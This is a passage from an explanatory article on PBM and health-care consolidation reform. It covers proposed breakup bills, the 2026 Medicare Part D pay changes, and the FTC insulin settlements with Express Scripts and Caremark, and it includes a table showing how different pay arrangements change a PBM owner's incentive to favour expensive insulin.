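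Bills in Congress would go further than the states have. The Break Up Big Medicine Act, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, would ban common ownership across insurers, PBMs, pharmacies, wholesalers and other parts of health care, according to Mintz (2026). A narrower bill would make companies that own an insurer or PBM sell their pharmacies. Its sponsors reintroduced it on May 13, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Tennessee becomes 2nd state to ban PBMs from owning pharmacies*). Neither bill has become law.

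The case for splitting PBMs from pharmacies is stronger than the case for splitting insurers from clinics. The evidence of high internal prices is clearest for drugs, and filling a prescription requires less coordination than treating a chronic illness. Separating an insurer from its clinics could end useful programs such as the nurse calls, unless a contract between the two companies rewarded the clinics for keeping patients healthy.

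### Changing how PBMs are paid

Congress chose a less disruptive remedy for Medicare Part D, the prescription drug program, in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2026, which became law in February. The act separates PBMs' pay in Part D from drugs' list prices and rebates (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). Becker's Hospital Review calls the changes the first major PBM reforms to Part D in nearly 20 years.

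The FTC is seeking a similar change in employer plans by settling its insulin case. In July 2026 Caremark agreed to terms much like those Express Scripts accepted in February. The FTC estimates that the Caremark settlement will save consumers up to $8.5 billion over ten years, with up to $4.5 billion more from rebates passed on at the pharmacy counter. The case against Optum Rx has been on hold since June while the agency considers a proposed settlement, Healthcare Dive reports.

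The earlier insulin example, with identical versions priced at $300 and $100, shows what a change in pay can do. Here is what the PBM's owner earns per prescription under three arrangements.

| How the owner earns money | $300 version | $100 version | Gain from choosing the $300 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A share of the rebate | $21 | $0 | +$21 |
| A flat fee of $8 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| A flat fee of $8, plus 4 percent of the list price at its own pharmacy | $20 | $12 | +$8 |

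Under the flat fee alone, the owner earns no more from the expensive insulin, so even a model built to maximize the owner's income would not favor it. The flat fee is more reliable than inspecting the model, because an inspection can miss a hidden weight and the company can change the model afterward. But the last row shows that the owner can still profit from the expensive insulin through another of its businesses. FTC staff found that PBMs tended to take their profit at the pharmacy when they owned it, so regulators have reason to expect this.

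The Express Scripts settlement addresses part of that risk. Under its standard arrangement with community pharmacies, Express Scripts will pay the actual cost of a drug plus a dispensing fee, according to the FTC. The agency's summary describes no similar limit on what Express Scripts pays its own pharmacies. However, the settlement requires reports to employers on individual drugs, which could help them notice a markup.

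The think tank American Action Forum objects that the Express Scripts settlement does nothing about the underlying cost of health care. The insulin example partly supports this. The manufacturer receives $90 after the rebate for one version and $100 for the other, so switching to the version with the lower list price doesn't reduce total spending. But the switch does change whose interests the drug list serves, because it mainly helps patients who pay the list price, at their employer's expense.

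Flat pay also makes a PBM indifferent between the two versions, not loyal to the patient. A model trained on old drug lists could keep choosing the $300 version, and the owner would have little reason to correct it. The Express Scripts order addresses this directly by banning the company from preferring the expensive version. A monitor will check compliance for three years, according to Goodwin (2026), and the order would last ten. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Express Scripts Order Completes Drug Benefit Manager Overhaul* reports that most of the changes are due by January 1, 2028. If the monitor saves the drug lists and the software's rankings from before that date, comparing them with later ones will show whether the model's choices changed along with the pay.
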